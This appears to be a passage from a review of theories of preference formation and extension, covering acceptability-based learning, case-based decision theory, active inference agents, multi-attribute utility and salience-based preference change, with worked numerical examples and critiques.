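Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, object that most models of how preferences form already assume that options have numerical values. These models use learning only to separate the values from noise, and never explain where the values came from. The agent in Srivastava and Schrater's model has no access to such values. It remembers the context of each past choice, the options on offer, and which of them were acceptable. An acceptable option need not have been better than the others. A person may take a sandwich because it was nearest or because a colleague asked her to, but the model considers only that she took it.

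The model makes three assumptions. *Acceptability* means that the agent can mark each option in every remembered choice as acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0). Averaging the marks for an option x over many choices in the same context c gives the probability p(r|x,c) that x is acceptable there. *Availability* means that the agent also remembers which options were on offer, which gives the probability p(x|c) of meeting x in that context. *Memory similarity* means that when the agent faces a new set of options, o, it is more likely to recall past contexts that share more items with o. Each context's weight, p(c|o), therefore increases with this overlap and with how often the agent has met the context.

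The agent then scores each option by its *relative desirability*:

R(x) = Σ_c p(r|x,c) p(x|c) p(c|o) / Σ_c p(x|c) p(c|o).

This is an average of how acceptable x has been in the past. A context counts for more if the agent often met x there and if it resembles the present one.

Suppose a woman has eaten soup and curry at workday lunches and on evenings out. Soup was acceptable to her with probability 0.9 at lunch and 0.2 in the evening, and curry with probability 0.5 at lunch and 1.0 in the evening. Each dish was on half of the menus in both contexts, so p(x|c) is 0.5 throughout and cancels out. She now sees a menu that looks mostly like a lunch menu, so lunches get a weight of 0.8 and evenings a weight of 0.2. The scores are

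soup: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

curry: 0.5 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.60.

If the menu had looked mostly like an evening menu and the weights had been swapped, soup would have scored 0.34 and curry 0.90. The order would have been reversed even though her record was the same. The order switches when the weight of lunches falls below two thirds.

Uneven availability can also change the order. If soup had been on only 10 percent of lunch menus but 90 percent of evening menus, soup would score 0.42 instead of 0.76 on the lunch-like menu, and curry would rank first. She would like soup at lunch as much as before, but most of her memories of soup would come from evenings, when she seldom wanted it.

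### Menus that reverse a preference

Because the weights depend on the menu, adding an option can reverse the order of two others. In a well-known thought experiment, Luce and Raiffa described a diner who orders salmon when offered only salmon and steak. The waiter then mentions frog legs are also available, and the diner switches to steak. No fixed pair of numbers for salmon and steak can produce both choices. The usual explanation is that frog legs suggest a good chef, who is unlikely to burn a steak.

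In Srivastava and Schrater's version, the diner has found salmon acceptable with probability 0.7 in restaurants with the short menu and 0.3 in better restaurants with the longer one. The probabilities for steak are reversed, so he prefers salmon when he sees the short menu. When he hears about the frog legs, he recalls both sorts of restaurant. If he thinks it 60 percent likely that he is in the better sort, the probability of being acceptable is 0.46 for salmon and 0.54 for steak, so he prefers steak without needing any opinion about eating frog legs.

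Psychologists and economists have found many such reversals, which they call context effects, and the model accommodates several of them:

- In the *attraction effect*, a shopper is undecided between two laptops until the shop adds a third, which resembles the first but is clearly worse. She then leans towards the first, which now has a comparison in its favour.
- In the *similarity effect*, the newcomer resembles her favourite and she turns to the other laptop. The newcomer brings up more memories in which the favourite counts as available, but none in which it was acceptable.
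- In the *compromise effect*, an option that she ranked second becomes her choice once it lies between two others.
- In the *reference point effect*, the value of an outcome shifts with the range of alternatives. Vlaev and colleagues found that people paid much more to avoid a medium electric shock when the other shocks were mild than when they were severe.

An experiment by Egan and colleagues shows how a single choice can affect later ones. They offered stickers to children and M&M's to capuchin monkeys until they had found three colours that each child or monkey liked equally. A child who had chosen green over red, for example, then tended to choose blue over red as well. Egan and colleagues attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that conflict with one's actions. Srivastava and Schrater think the later choice isn't irrational, because red has already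 been rejected once and blue has not.

These explanations depend heavily on the background preferences that Srivastava and Schrater assume for each effect. They acknowledge this, and describe the theory as a formal container for the evidence rather than the explanation itself. The theory does make one prediction that separates it from a rival view, which holds that new options give people information about their stable preferences. On the rival view, a reversal shouldn't recur once the shopper has the information. Srivastava and Schrater predict that she will return to her original choice when she sees the original pair again, and that the effect can then be repeated. They cite experimental and market evidence of repeated reversals. The prediction fits the laptop example better than the diner example, because the diner should still know how good the chef is after the frog legs run out.

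### When the scores form one fixed ranking

Economists usually assume that a person has a single ranking of options, whatever the menu. Srivastava and Schrater give three conditions under which their scores reproduce such a ranking, and so behave like an ordinal utility function:

1. If the agent prefers x to y in one context, it prefers x to y in every context that contains both.
2. If it prefers x to y in one context and y to z in another, it prefers x to z in all of them.
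3. The number of contexts in which x has appeared without y equals the number in which y has appeared without x.

The conditions on consistency and transitivity have counterparts in standard utility theory, but the condition on exposure does not. Srivastava and Schrater think the exposure condition holds in models where every option is always available and in experiments where participants see all the options equally often, both of which economists often study. It is likely to fail in ordinary life, where people on low incomes may seldom see luxury goods among their options.

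Equal exposure alone doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose x and y each appeared on four menus. On the one menu they shared, the agent accepted x and refused y. It also refused x on three menus that offered something better, and accepted y on three menus that offered only something worse. All of these choices fit a single ranking with x above y. But if the shared menu has a weight of 0.25 and each of the other six has a weight of 0.125, x scores 0.4 and y scores 0.6. An option can score well because the alternatives were poor, so the condition must require x and y to have had comparable alternatives as well as equal exposure.

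### Case-based decision theory

Srivastava and Schrater present their model as a generalisation of *case-based decision theory*, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1995. A case in this theory consists of a problem, what the agent did about it, and the result. To evaluate an act x in a new situation o, the agent adds up the utilities of the results that x has had before, each multiplied by the similarity between the old problem and the new one. In Srivastava and Schrater's notation, this is

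U(x) = Σ_{(c,x,r) ∈ M} s(c,o) u(r),

where M is the agent's memory, s measures similarity and u gives the utility of a result. For example, a traveller may have stayed with a hotel chain twice, once with a result worth 4 and once with a result worth −1. If the first town has a similarity of 0.5 to the one she is visiting now and the second a similarity of 1, she values another stay at 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1.

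Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent needs a utility for every result it remembers, so their theory extends the values of old results to new problems but doesn't explain where those values come from. Srivastava and Schrater replace those utilities with counts of acceptance and rejection. In support, they cite gambling experiments in which players consistently preferred options that won more often, even when those options had a lower expected value.

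Counting wins ignores the size of each gain or loss. An option that gains a dollar nine times out of ten and loses a hundred dollars the tenth time could have a score of 0.9. Srivastava and Schrater accept that people are much more likely to choose an option worth $20,000 than one worth $2. They had already extended their framework to account for amounts in a 2014 paper with E. Vul, *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation*.

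The two formulas also treat repetition differently. In case-based decision theory, a café the agent has visited twenty times, with a result worth 1 each time, scores 20 if the situations are fully similar. A restaurant it has visited once, with a result worth 10, scores 10. Srivastava and Schrater's score divides by exposure, so twenty acceptable visits to the café count for no more than a single visit.

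### New menus, but not new dishes

The acceptability model can compare options that the agent has never had to choose between. Suppose a diner has chosen between salmon and steak in some restaurants and between lamb and steak in others, and finds salmon acceptable 80 percent of the time and lamb 60 percent. On a menu with only salmon and lamb, he recalls both kinds of restaurant and ranks salmon above lamb. In this report's terms, he is extending his ordering to changed circumstances, because the dishes are familiar and only the set of options is new.

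Even this step assumes that the two acceptance rates are comparable. If the steak was usually excellent in the restaurants that served lamb and usually burnt in those that served salmon, he had a better alternative to lamb than to salmon, so the higher acceptance rate for salmon is weak evidence about which of the two he would prefer.

The model also requires the diner to recognise at least one dish. Srivastava and Schrater measure similarity by the overlap between menus and set it to zero for menus that share no item. A diner who has only seen salmon, steak and lamb on menus would recall nothing useful in a restaurant that served dosas and idlis. If the restaurant also served lamb, he could recall his old menus and score the lamb, but this would not help him choose between a dosa and an idli.

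The score of an item the agent has never met depends on how one defines p(x|c), the probability of meeting the item in a remembered context. If this probability is zero, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. In an earlier version of the model, from *Rational inference of relative preferences* (2012), an item has zero desirability in any context that doesn't contain it, but p(x|c) is still positive because each mismatch reduces it only slightly. With twenty possible items, p(x|c) would be 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. The new item's score is therefore zero divided by a positive number, which is zero.

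The 2015 version also sets the evidence to zero where relevant comparisons are missing. Srivastava and Schrater consider this a strength because the agent can still operate when its history has gaps. But a dish that the diner has refused every time also scores zero, so he would rank two unfamiliar foods, a dosa and an idli, level with the food he dislikes most, although he has no evidence against them. By contrast, the woman who had tasted only a lychee gave unfamiliar outcomes a mean of 0 on a scale that also had negative values, so she could rank them above outcomes she knew to be bad.

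In both papers, Srivastava and Schrater mention measuring similarity by attributes instead of by shared items as a possible remedy. The agent could then evaluate a dosa partly from its record with other crisp or savoury foods. In the 2012 paper, they suggest that this would let the agent transfer preferences to "entirely new possibilities", but they also concede that a Bayesian agent of this kind starts with a fixed list of possibilities, including ones it has never observed.

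### Preferences as expectations

*Active inference*, a neuroscience framework associated with Karl Friston, offers another way to learn preferences without rewards. An active inference agent tries to predict its observations and acts to make its expectations come true. Its preferences are themselves expectations, expressed as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent that prefers warmth to cold gives warmth a higher probability and plans accordingly. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia et al., 2022) distinguishes preferences over observations, such as a particular camera image, from preferences over the agent's internal states. Preferred observations are easy to specify from snapshots of the desired result, but detailed ones are generally hard to match.

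The agent chooses between plans by their *expected free energy*, where lower is better. Part of this quantity rewards a plan for reducing the agent's uncertainty about the world. The part that expresses preferences is called *risk*, and measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts from a plan, Q(s), diverge from the outcomes it prefers, P\*(s):

risk = Σ_s Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P\*(s)].

If the agent is certain that a plan leads to one outcome s, the risk is −ln P\*(s). An outcome with a preference probability of 0.5 has a risk of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a risk of 3.00. So when the outcome is certain, ln P\*(s) serves as a utility function.

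Researchers usually fix P\* in advance. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) argue in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that specifying this distribution amounts to designing a reward function in reinforcement learning, although active inference is supposed to do without rewards. If they are right, calling preferences "expectations" doesn't explain where the preferences come from.

### Pepper

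Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, describe a mechanism called Pepper that lets the agent learn the distribution itself. The agent first learns a world model from the results of random actions, and the researchers then freeze the model. Next, the agent acts for a short episode and stores what happened. After each episode it adds to a count for every state it was in, and it uses the new counts to plan in the next episode. The counts start out equal, and a learning rate α determines how much each visit adds. (Technically, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which represents uncertainty about a set of probabilities.)

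Suppose an agent can be in a kitchen, a hall, a garden or a cellar. Each count starts at 1, and α is 1. In its first episode the agent spends six steps in the kitchen, three in the hall, one in the garden and none in the cellar. The counts are then 7, 4, 2 and 1, so the expected preference probabilities are 0.50, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.07. If the next episode is the same, the probability for the cellar falls to 0.04, even further below the kitchen's, although the agent has learned nothing about the cellar.

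Sajid and colleagues first tested Pepper in FrozenLake, a grid world of frozen tiles, holes and a goal. In the original version, an agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.25 for moving into a hole. The researchers removed these rewards, added a sub-goal tile and started the agent in a different place in each episode. In some conditions the map stayed the same, and in others it changed every 40, 20 or 10 steps, or at every step. Each agent had 50 episodes to form preferences, and they repeated the runs with ten random seeds.

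On a constant map, agents that learned preferences over states settled into a small part of the lake and became more confident over time that they preferred it. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps, measured by the distance between their paths in different episodes. When it changed at every step, they went back to satisfying their preferences. These agents had come to prefer two locations and moved directly to one of them, however the map changed.

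Other agents learned preferences over the reward signal, which Pepper treats as just another observation, without any assumption that more is better. Some of them preferred sub-goal tiles to neutral ones. But the counts were generally biased towards neutral tiles, because they covered much of the map.

The second environment, TileWorld, was a small three-dimensional room with red and green floor tiles and grey walls. The agent saw it as images of 32 by 32 pixels. The floor switched between its original pattern and random ones. Both kinds of agent came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and an agent that started next to a wall stayed there. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the count for grey walls grew, the small number of possible states, and a world model that could predict what would happen next.

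### The familiar and the preferred

The grey walls show the main objection to Pepper, which is that counting makes the agent prefer whatever is familiar. Someone who has had headaches most days for ten years has spent far more time with headaches than at concerts. An agent that learned as Pepper does would therefore prefer the headaches and plan to have more of them.

Sajid and colleagues intend the link between familiarity and preference. They think that an adaptive agent learns the preferences that best reflect its environment, and that organisms need predictable states to survive. This is partly right, because an animal that is still alive has spent nearly all its time at temperatures and oxygen levels it can survive, so how often it has been in a state is evidence about whether that state is safe. But this evidence can't rank the states an animal can survive, such as having a headache.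 Sajid and colleagues also recognise that learned preferences may conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example.

Another reply is that expected free energy also favours plans that reduce uncertainty, so an agent may visit the cellar because it knows little about it. In a changing environment, its preferences can stay uncertain and it may keep exploring. But exploring doesn't correct how the agent evaluates what it finds. If it finds a flood in the cellar, the visit still raises the cellar's count. When Sajid and colleagues removed the accumulated counts, agents explored consistently, but removing the counts also removes the preferences the agents learned.

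Active inference has faced a similar objection, known as the dark room problem. An agent that wants its expectations to come true should seemingly stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. The usual answer is that people and animals don't expect to live in dark rooms, because evolution has given them other expectations. That answer works for preferences an agent has from the start, but not for preferences it gets from counting, since after enough episodes in a dark room the agent would prefer to be there.

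Srivastava and Schrater's model is less exposed to the objection because it counts acceptance instead of occurrence. For example, suppose a commuter has taken a crowded train on 120 of the 200 days when it was an option, and went on both of the seaside holidays that her friends proposed. She has never spent a night on a sleeper train. Each journey on the crowded train was worth 0.1 to her and each holiday 5. If all her past situations are equally relevant, the three methods score the outcomes as follows:

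| Outcome | Case-based total | Acceptance rate | Share of Pepper's counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded train | 12 | 0.6 | 0.968 |
| Seaside holiday | 10 | 1.0 | 0.024 |
| Sleeper train | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |

The acceptance rate follows the 2012 treatment of new items, and Pepper's counts start at 1. Only the acceptance rate puts the holiday above the crowded train, but all three methods put the sleeper train last. Under case-based decision theory, she would prefer the sleeper train to the crowded train if each crowded journey had been worth −0.1, because the crowded train's total would then be −12. That preference would come entirely from her disappointment with the crowded train. None of the methods lets her rank the sleeper train against an ocean cruise if she has tried neither, because the two would tie.

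Srivastava and Schrater note that acceptance can also reinforce itself, because someone who makes a choice under social pressure adds it to her history and becomes more likely to make it again. An employee who always orders what her manager orders will build up an excellent record for those dishes, which the model can't distinguish from a record of dishes she likes. Srivastava and Schrater also leave out what people learn from others about untried options, although they accept it as a legitimate source of information about acceptability. Other passengers' reactions to sleeper trains would give the commuter some evidence about them, if she trusted that her own reaction would be similar.

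### When an unfamiliar plan looks better

Torresan and colleagues found the opposite bias in agents with fixed preferences. They placed agents in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid, with the goal in the bottom right. Each agent had 200 episodes to learn how its actions moved it. It could consider 256 plans of four moves each, only six of which reached the goal.

The agents' preference distributions differed in two ways. A *hard* preference put nearly all the probability on one square, while a *soft* preference spread it over several squares according to their distance from the target. Some agents also had *goal shaping*, meaning a separate preference distribution for each step, which gave them intermediate targets along a route. Each of the four combinations had ten agents.

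All ten agents with hard preferences and goal shaping reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences and goal shaping took longer, and some still failed occasionally in later episodes. Without goal shaping, performance dropped sharply at around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60 percent of agents succeeding in most episodes. Soft preferences had a slight advantage in this condition. The agents without intermediate targets made more mistakes but discovered all six routes and learned more about how the grid worked. Torresan and colleagues suggest this might make them more robust if something blocked one of the routes.

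Without goal shaping, agents sometimes rated plans that failed above plans that worked, because they had rarely tried the failing plans and couldn't predict where those plans led. Suppose the preference distribution gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A plan that certainly leads to a wrong square at some step has a risk of 4.61 for that step. If the agent can't predict where it will be and gives all nine squares equal probability, the risk is only 1.91. A familiar plan that reaches the goal on its fourth move passes through three other squares first, so its total risk is about 13.9. A completely unknown plan has a total risk of 7.6 over four steps, so the agent rates it as less risky than a plan it is certain will succeed.

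Torresan and colleagues point out that this can be useful, because it makes agents try neglected plans and learn where they lead. The agents also often reached the goal despite these ratings, because they chose each move by adding up its support from all the plans. But the unfamiliar plans looked good only because the agents couldn't predict their results. If an agent had learned that such a plan led to a wrong square at every step, the plan's risk would have risen to 18.4. An agent's ignorance can change its ranking without giving it any evidence of value, both when Pepper's counts work against unfamiliar outcomes and when the risk term favours unfamiliar plans.

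Soft preferences made an agent less likely to overrate a failing plan in this way. They also ranked squares that the agent had never visited, which Pepper could not have done by counting visits. However, Torresan and colleagues built this ranking in by giving more probability to squares nearer the goal, and they leave how an agent could learn its preferences to future work. Distance was informative about the unvisited squares because every square has a distance to the goal, and in an empty grid a nearer square leaves fewer moves to make.

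## Extending preferences through shared properties

If a diner has never eaten a dosa or an idli, methods that count his past choices leave the two tied. But he has eaten other foods with many of the same properties. A dosa is a thin, crisp pancake and an idli is a soft steamed cake, both made from a fermented batter of rice and lentils. If he has always preferred crisp food to soft food, and the dishes seem alike to him in other ways, he can rank the dosa first. This assumes that he will like crispness about as much in a dosa as he did in toast.

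### Adding up the parts

Decision analysts, who help people with complicated choices, have a standard version of this method called *multi-attribute utility theory*. They describe each outcome as a list of attributes, such as the rent, size and location of a flat. In the simplest version, they value each attribute separately and add up the values:

U(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + v_k(x_k).

Here x_j is the level of attribute j in outcome x, and v_j(x_j) is what that level is worth. If flats differ in five attributes with four levels each, there are 1,024 possible flats, but a person needs only 20 numbers to rank them all. She can learn the numbers from a small share of the flats and apply them to the rest. (Inverse reinforcement learning often relies on a similar saving, by treating reward as a weighted sum of features.)

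The additive form requires the attributes to be *independent*, meaning that a person's preferences over some of them don't depend on the levels of the others. If she prefers a garden to a balcony in a cheap flat, she must also prefer it in an expensive one, because the two expensive flats have the same rent term, which cancels when she compares them.

With only two attributes, independence doesn't guarantee that preferences can be represented by adding up a value for each attribute. Suppose a traveller grades hotels from 1 to 3 for comfort and for location, and always prefers more of either. She ranks a hotel with comfort 1 and location 2 above one with comfort 2 and location 1, so improving location from 1 to 2 must be worth more to her than the same improvement in comfort. She also ranks comfort 2 with location 3 above comfort 3 with location 2, so improving location from 2 to 3 must also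 be worth more than the same improvement in comfort. It follows that improving location from 1 to 3 must be worth more than improving comfort from 1 to 3. But she ranks comfort 3 with location 1 above comfort 1 with location 3, so no values for comfort and location can be added to produce all three preferences. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that an additive representation does exist when at least three attributes matter, every group of attributes is independent of the rest, and the preferences are continuous.

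### What a ranking of properties settles

An agent can often extend its preferences without knowing the exact values. Suppose a walker likes routes with shade (A), a view (B) or a café (C), in that order. She has walked one route with each feature and one with none, but never a route with two. If the features add up, with values a > b > c > 0, then:

- A with B beats A with C, because the shade cancels and b is greater than c.
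- A with C beats B with C, because the café cancels and a is greater than b.
- A alone may or may not beat B with C. With values of 5, 3 and 1, the shaded route wins by 5 to 4. With values of 5, 4 and 3, it loses by 5 to 7.

A route with all three features comes first, and the routes with only B, only C and no features come last, in that order. The assumption that the features add up reduces the number of ways to fit the four new combinations into her ranking of the four old routes from 1,680 to two. These two strict rankings differ only in whether the route with only A ranks above the route with B and C.

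Comparing those two routes once would show which she prefers, and would settle other comparisons too. If she prefers the shaded route, she should also prefer a route with shade and a river to one with a view, a café and a river. However, the number of unsettled comparisons grows quickly with the number of features. With four features, 14 strict rankings are possible, still far fewer than the 174 billion that would otherwise fit her experience.

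### Salient properties

Multi-attribute utility theory usually keeps the list of relevant properties fixed. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, let it change with the agent's situation. They call the properties an agent focuses on at a given time *motivationally salient*, and the set of these, M, the agent's *motivational state*. Someone who has had gallstones, for example, may start choosing food for its effect on her health and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

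Dietrich and List assume that a stable *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties, underlies these changing preferences. An agent in state M weakly prefers alternative x to y exactly when M(x), the set of salient properties that x has, ranks at least as high as M(y).

Their example is a choice between four cakes, which may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The agent's weighing relation puts the combination of sweet and healthy first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. This one relation produces four different preference orderings:

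| Salient properties | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Both > healthy only > sweet only > neither |
| Sweetness | Both = sweet only > healthy only = neither |
| Health | Both = healthy only > sweet only = neither |
| None | All four tie |

If health stops being salient, the agent goes from preferring the healthy, unsweetened cake to preferring the sweet, unhealthy one, even though she has learned nothing new about either cake. Dietrich and List think this can explain why a man struggling with alcohol might refuse to enter a bar. He prefers not to drink, but he foresees that the tempting properties of wine will become salient once he is inside.

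The theory rests on two axioms. The first is that only salient properties motivate an agent, so it is indifferent between alternatives with the same salient properties. The second is that a preference between two alternatives doesn't change when a property that neither of them has becomes salient. Dietrich and List prove that an agent satisfies both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation produces its preferences in every state. The theorem requires that the properties common to any two possible states also form a possible state.

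The proof also shows how preferences carry over to new outcomes. Suppose an agent compares x with y in one state and x′ with y′ in another. In the first state, x and y have the same salient properties that x′ and y′, respectively, have in the second. Reducing both states to the properties they share removes from each state only properties that the alternatives compared there lack, so by the second axiom the agent's preferences don't change. By the first axiom, the agent is indifferent in the reduced state between x and x′, and between y and y′. The agent must therefore rank x against y as it ranks x′ against y′.

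So if x and y are familiar cakes and x′ and y′ come from a bakery the agent has never visited, her preference between x and y determines her preference between x′ and y′. But this works only for combinations of properties she has already compared. Someone who has ranked healthy cakes above sweet ones, and sweet ones above plain ones, could rank a cake that is both sweet and healthy last without violating either axiom.

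A stronger version of the second axiom would rule this out. It requires a preference to stay the same when *any* property that doesn't distinguish the two alternatives becomes salient, including one they share. If every subset of a possible state is also possible, this makes the weighing relation *separable*, so adding the same property to two combinations never changes their order. Since sweet beats plain, sweet and healthy must then beat healthy alone. Separability lets an agent rank new combinations, and it is enough for the walker's conclusions about routes with two features. But Dietrich and List generally defend only the weaker axiom, because they don't want to rule out properties that affect one another.

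They do derive an additive form in a related model, in which alternatives have positions on several dimensions instead of simply having or lacking properties. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, show that if at least three dimensions can each produce a strict preference by themselves, two similar axioms are equivalent to the formula

u_S(x) = Σ_{j ∈ S} v_j(x_j),

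where S is the set of salient dimensions. Without the axioms, a person with ten dimensions could need a separate utility function for each of the 1,024 sets that might be salient. With them, she needs ten value functions, each covering one dimension.

Suppose a wine drinker has tried neither of two wines. She values the first at 3 for sweetness, 2 for price and 0 for oak, and the second at 2, 2 and 4. If only sweetness and price are salient, she prefers the first by 5 to 4. If oak becomes salient too, she prefers the second by 8 to 5. She may have known about the oak all along. However, the formula assumes that she already has a value function for oak before oak has motivated her, and leaves unexplained how she acquired that function.

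### When properties affect one another

Sugar improves lemon juice but spoils a steak, so its value depends on what it accompanies. Interactions like this can also overturn the walker's conclusions. Suppose shade is worth 5 to her, a view 4 and a café 3, but she values the café mainly as a place to cool down, so it adds only 1 on a shaded route. Shade with a café is then worth 6 and a view with a café 7, even though she prefers shade alone to a view alone. In 2018, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues reported a real interaction in food. People valued the combination of fat and carbohydrate more than the separate effects of the two would predict.

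Dietrich and List suggest merging dimensions that interact into one. The walker could treat shade and cafés as a single attribute with four levels: shade only, a café only, both, and neither. This makes the sum correct again, but she can no longer work out what the two are worth together from her experience of each. She needs to have walked a shaded route with a café, or one she considers similar.

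If she allowed every interaction, she would need a value for each feature, a correction for each pair and another for all three together. That makes seven numbers for seven combinations, so she could learn nothing about some combinations from her experience of the others. With ten features, a simple sum takes 10 numbers, a sum with corrections for pairs takes 55, and one with every interaction takes 1,023. An agent can therefore learn some interactions, but it has to assume that most are negligible.

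### Tea-jelly and mixed juices

*To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* notes that new options often arise when someone combines familiar goods, and discusses an experiment by the neuroscientists Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens. In 2013, they created 13 foods from pairs of familiar ingredients that their participants had never tasted together, including tea-jelly, beetroot custard and an avocado and raspberry smoothie. One group of 19 people saw the foods but could not taste or smell them. Another 19 tasted each one once.

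In a brain scanner, participants chose between pairs of the new foods, knowing they would have to eat the food they picked in one of the choices. Afterwards, they bid for the foods in an auction designed to reveal what each was worth to them. The two groups chose with similar consistency. They also placed similar values on the foods that the researchers studied most closely, so on average, people who had only imagined tea-jelly were not detectably wrong about it. With groups this small, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

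The researchers also tested whether people imagine tea-jelly by recalling tea and jelly. They used the tendency of a group of neurons to respond less when it has just been active. Participants learned to associate abstract shapes with two of the new foods and their ingredients, then imagined each food when its shape appeared. Among those who had never tasted the mixtures, the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory, responded less to tea-jelly after tea than after an unrelated ingredient such as avocado. This suggests that imagining the mixture involved some of the same neurons as imagining the ingredient.

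The medial prefrontal cortex also responded less to tea after jelly, as if the two memories had become linked. Across the whole experiment, the link was stronger in people who valued the new foods more highly (the correlation was 0.47 in the medial prefrontal cortex and 0.58 in the hippocampus), but it had almost no relation to how much they valued the ingredients.

The reduced response to mixtures faded after the first third of the experiment, although participants became faster and more accurate at imagining the foods. Barron and colleagues think that people had by then formed a separate representation of tea-jelly and no longer had to assemble it. The reduction was also weaker in participants who had tasted the mixtures, clearly in the hippocampus but only marginally in the medial prefrontal cortex (p = 0.053). A single taste may therefore reduce the need to construct a value from memories.

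These measurements support the idea that people bring together memories of the ingredients, but they don't show how people turn two memories into one value. Later work suggests that the medial frontal cortex is good at adapting to what matters in a task. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* (2022) describes an experiment in which people learned sequences of locations on a grid. At first, activity in part of this region reflected the distances between locations. Once distance became irrelevant, the activity came to reflect how often one location followed another.

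In *Chimpanzees Predict the Hedonic Outcome of Novel Taste Combinations*, Sauciuc and Persson (2020) tested a rule for combining values. They ranked four juices by each chimpanzee's preference, from 1 for the least preferred to 4 for the favourite. The chimpanzees then chose between a single juice and a mixture of two, which the experimenter blended in front of them. The predicted rank of a mixture was the average of its ingredients' ranks, so a mixture of the juices ranked 4 and 3 had a predicted rank of 3.5. Each chimpanzee faced 24 such choices, twice each.

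Only two of the five chimpanzees formed preferences stable enough to take the test, one of them with two sets of juices. Their choices matched the predictions 85 percent of the time. Sauciuc and Persson applied the same rule to the earlier results from *Affective forecasting in an orangutan*, where it matched 94 percent of the orangutan's choices and 85 percent of the choices made by ten people.

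The high scores are weaker evidence for averaging than they seem. In 20 of the 24 choices, the single juice ranks at least as high as the mixture's better ingredient or no higher than its worse one. In those choices, any animal that expects a mixture to taste better than its worse ingredient and worse than its better one will choose as predicted, regardless of how much more it likes one juice than another. Two of the other choices are predicted ties. The last two depend on the size of the gaps between juices, as does the choice between A alone and B with C. One of them is between the second-favourite juice and a mixture of the favourite and the least preferred. Averaging ranks favours the second-favourite, 3 to 2.5. But an animal that values the four juices at 10, 4, 3 and 0 would prefer the mixture, because its average value is 5 and the second-favourite's is 4.

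On these last two choices, people followed the average ranks in 25 of 40 trials and chimpanzees in 8 of 12. Neither result is clearly better than guessing. Subjects who deviated may still have been averaging, if the differences in how much they liked the juices were unequal. Sauciuc and Persson used these trials mainly to test whether the animals were only pursuing their favourite ingredient or avoiding the worst one. The male chimpanzee and the orangutan matched the averaging prediction every time, but the female chimpanzee did so only half the time.

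Averaging also conflicts with the walker's rule. If cherry and pineapple juice are both good, adding their values puts the mixture above pure cherry, while averaging puts it below. The conflict disappears if the relevant property is the *amount* of each juice. A glass with 10 ml of each has less cherry than a glass with 20 ml of cherry, so adding the value of each amount ranks the drinks in the same order as averaging. The same preferences can therefore follow either rule, depending on how one describes the drinks.

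### Properties that are new or in dispute

Some outcomes have a property that the agent has never encountered, so a sum over familiar properties omits it. A tourist who has never been weightless can't use her past holidays to decide whether a week in orbit would be better than a week at the coast. She may still be able to rank two space hotels by their views and food, because if weightlessness has the same value in both, it cancels. If she leaves weightlessness out of the sum, she is treating its value as zero, which she also has no evidence for.

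Even among familiar properties, an agent has to decide which ones to carry over. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste. If the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one, he asks why we shouldn't regard the colour of the cup as the only relevant property. That would predict the person's choice just as well. The two explanations make different predictions only for new outcomes, such as coffee in a blue cup and tea in a red one. The same ambiguity arises in trained systems whenever two features always occur together in their training.

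Schwarz regards the theory as a rebranded, somewhat more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, and he objects that Dietrich and List don't give an informative account of what makes a property relevant. If they defined the relevant properties as the agent's reasons for its preferences, they couldn't use those properties to explain what reasons are, and it would be unclear why a shift of attention should change them.

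Dietrich and List do leave salience undefined, and they leave it to psychology to determine which properties are salient. Their argument that the theory is testable partly answers the objection. If someone specifies which properties become salient in which observable contexts, and how the agent weighs them, the theory predicts the agent's preferences. Switching the cups would then refute the hypothesis about colour. Even the modest hypothesis that at most three properties are ever salient at once implies that an agent can't sort outcomes into more than eight levels of preference. This is a good answer for a scientist who can run the test, but it is less useful to an agent that has to rank the blue cup of coffee before trying it.

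Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, question whether the weighing relation is as stable as the theory requires. In their example, a student called Paris is choosing between medicine, which a great professor teaches, and physics, which involves a lot of mathematics. Suppose she ranks having a great professor above having neither property, and having neither above any combination that includes mathematics. Then she can't strictly prefer physics to medicine, whichever properties are salient. If she came to love mathematics, her weighing relation would have to change, and Dietrich and List don't describe how that could happen. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that rationality or psychology rules out such a change.

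They also point out that the theory doesn't cover an agent that acquires a preference where it previously had none, because it assumes a complete ordering in every state. Dietrich and List say their approach can allow incomplete orderings. If the weighing relation doesn't rank two combinations relative to each other, the agent has no preference between the outcomes that have them. This accurately describes an agent facing an unfamiliar combination, but it doesn't help the agent form a preference.

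Schwarz also objects that the properties in Dietrich and List's model capture reasons that concern what ultimately matters to a person, but leave out reasons to think that an option will promote it. Rain is a reason of the second kind. It is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but when the outcomes are described fully, the choice is between being dry with a slightly awkward arm and being wet with both hands free. It rains in both cases, so rain isn't what makes the first outcome better. It matters because it makes the umbrella a way of staying dry. A traveller who had never seen volcanic ash fall might still want an umbrella under it, because she would expect the umbrella to keep the ash off her. She couldn't work that out from how much she likes umbrellas or their properties.

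## Computing new values from causes and needs

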